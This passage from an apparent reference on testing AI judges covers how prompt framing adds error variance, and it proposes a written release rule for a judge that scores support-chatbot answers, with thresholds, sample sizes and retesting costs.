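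Anand did not vary framing, but the formula extends to it easily. If a framing favors some systems over others, the error variance gains a term:

σ²(sf) / n(f)

Suppose this interaction typically moves a system's average by 0.1 points, so its variance is 0.01. With one randomly chosen framing, the minimum detectable difference can't fall below 1.96 × √0.02 = 0.28 points, however many questions and judges the company uses. With four framings, it can't fall below 0.14.

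A company choosing between chatbots should first decide how small a difference would change its choice, then design a test that can detect that difference. The company also needs to check the results against human opinion. On a set of news summaries, Anand raised Eρ² from 0.71 to 0.96 by adding judges and articles, but the rank correlation with expert ratings rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

### A written release rule

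The rule proposed below combines Zhu's argument for gold labels, Kane's idea of a tolerance and the design principles from earlier in this reference. No study has tested it as a whole. The example is an AI judge that scores a support chatbot's answers from 1 to 5 for factual accuracy, and answers that score at least 3 go to customers. The numbers are illustrative, and another team would need to set its own.

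| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Passing or failing single answers from this chatbot, in English |
| Framings covered | The answer as a bare statement, as the chatbot's reply, and as a customer's quotation, with fixed instructions |
| Largest severity shift | 0.10 points between any two framings, including the margin of error |
| Largest interaction | A standard deviation of 0.20 points |
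| Accuracy under the worst framing | Under 10% of bad answers pass and under 10% of good answers fail, by the upper 95% confidence limit |
| Sample | 200 good and 200 bad answers with gold labels, each to a different question, with two calls per framing |
| Unusable output | Counts as a wrong decision |
| Action on failure | No automatic decisions until the team has changed the set-up and passed a new test |
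| Retesting | After any change to the model version, instructions, rubric or framings |

The severity limit is based on how much a shift in severity affects pass/fail decisions. If the pass mark is near the average score and scores are as spread out as in the one-judge example, a shift of 0.10 points changes the pass rate by about 4 percentage points. The interaction limit keeps framing's effect on individual answers smaller than the random variation between identical calls, which was 0.32 points in that example.

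Separate accuracy thresholds for good and bad answers are safer than one overall threshold. If 90% of a chatbot's answers are good, a judge that passes everything is 90% accurate but catches none of the bad ones. Passing a bad answer also has different consequences from failing a good one, so a company might allow far fewer wrong passes than wrong failures.

With 200 answers in each group, the judge can make at most 12 mistakes per group under each framing, because 13 would put the upper confidence limit above 10%. The error rates are calculated from the first call only, since the company will use a single call. The second call helps separate the interaction from chance. The answers should come from real use and include borderline cases, because obviously bad answers would make the judge look better than it is.

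A judge has to pass under every framing, so adding framings can't help a poor judge pass. But it makes a good judge more likely to fail by chance, which is a reason to test only the framings the company needs.

A company that uses the judge for another purpose would keep most of this rule but replace the accuracy requirement. To rank responses, it could set a minimum for the lower confidence limit of Eρ² and report it with the standard error and the spread of the responses. To compare chatbots, it could require the minimum detectable difference to be smaller than the difference that would change its choice of chatbot.

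The judge in the one-judge example would fail this rule. Its typical framing shift is 0.22 points, its interaction is 0.39 points, and about 20% of its decisions at a pass mark of 3.0 are wrong, even before counting any disagreement with the gold labels. Averaging over four framings would reduce that to about 11%, still too many. The company could try clearer instructions, use a different judge or have people review the borderline answers, but it should test the new set-up on fresh answers. If it keeps adjusting the judge until it passes on the same 400 answers, the result will be too optimistic.

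Once the gold labels exist, repeating the full test costs about $10, based on 2,400 calls at the average price in Sunkavalli's audit. A quick severity check on a few essays or answers is useful for routine monitoring, but after a change of model version the company should run the full test, because a new version can have the same average score but react differently to framing.
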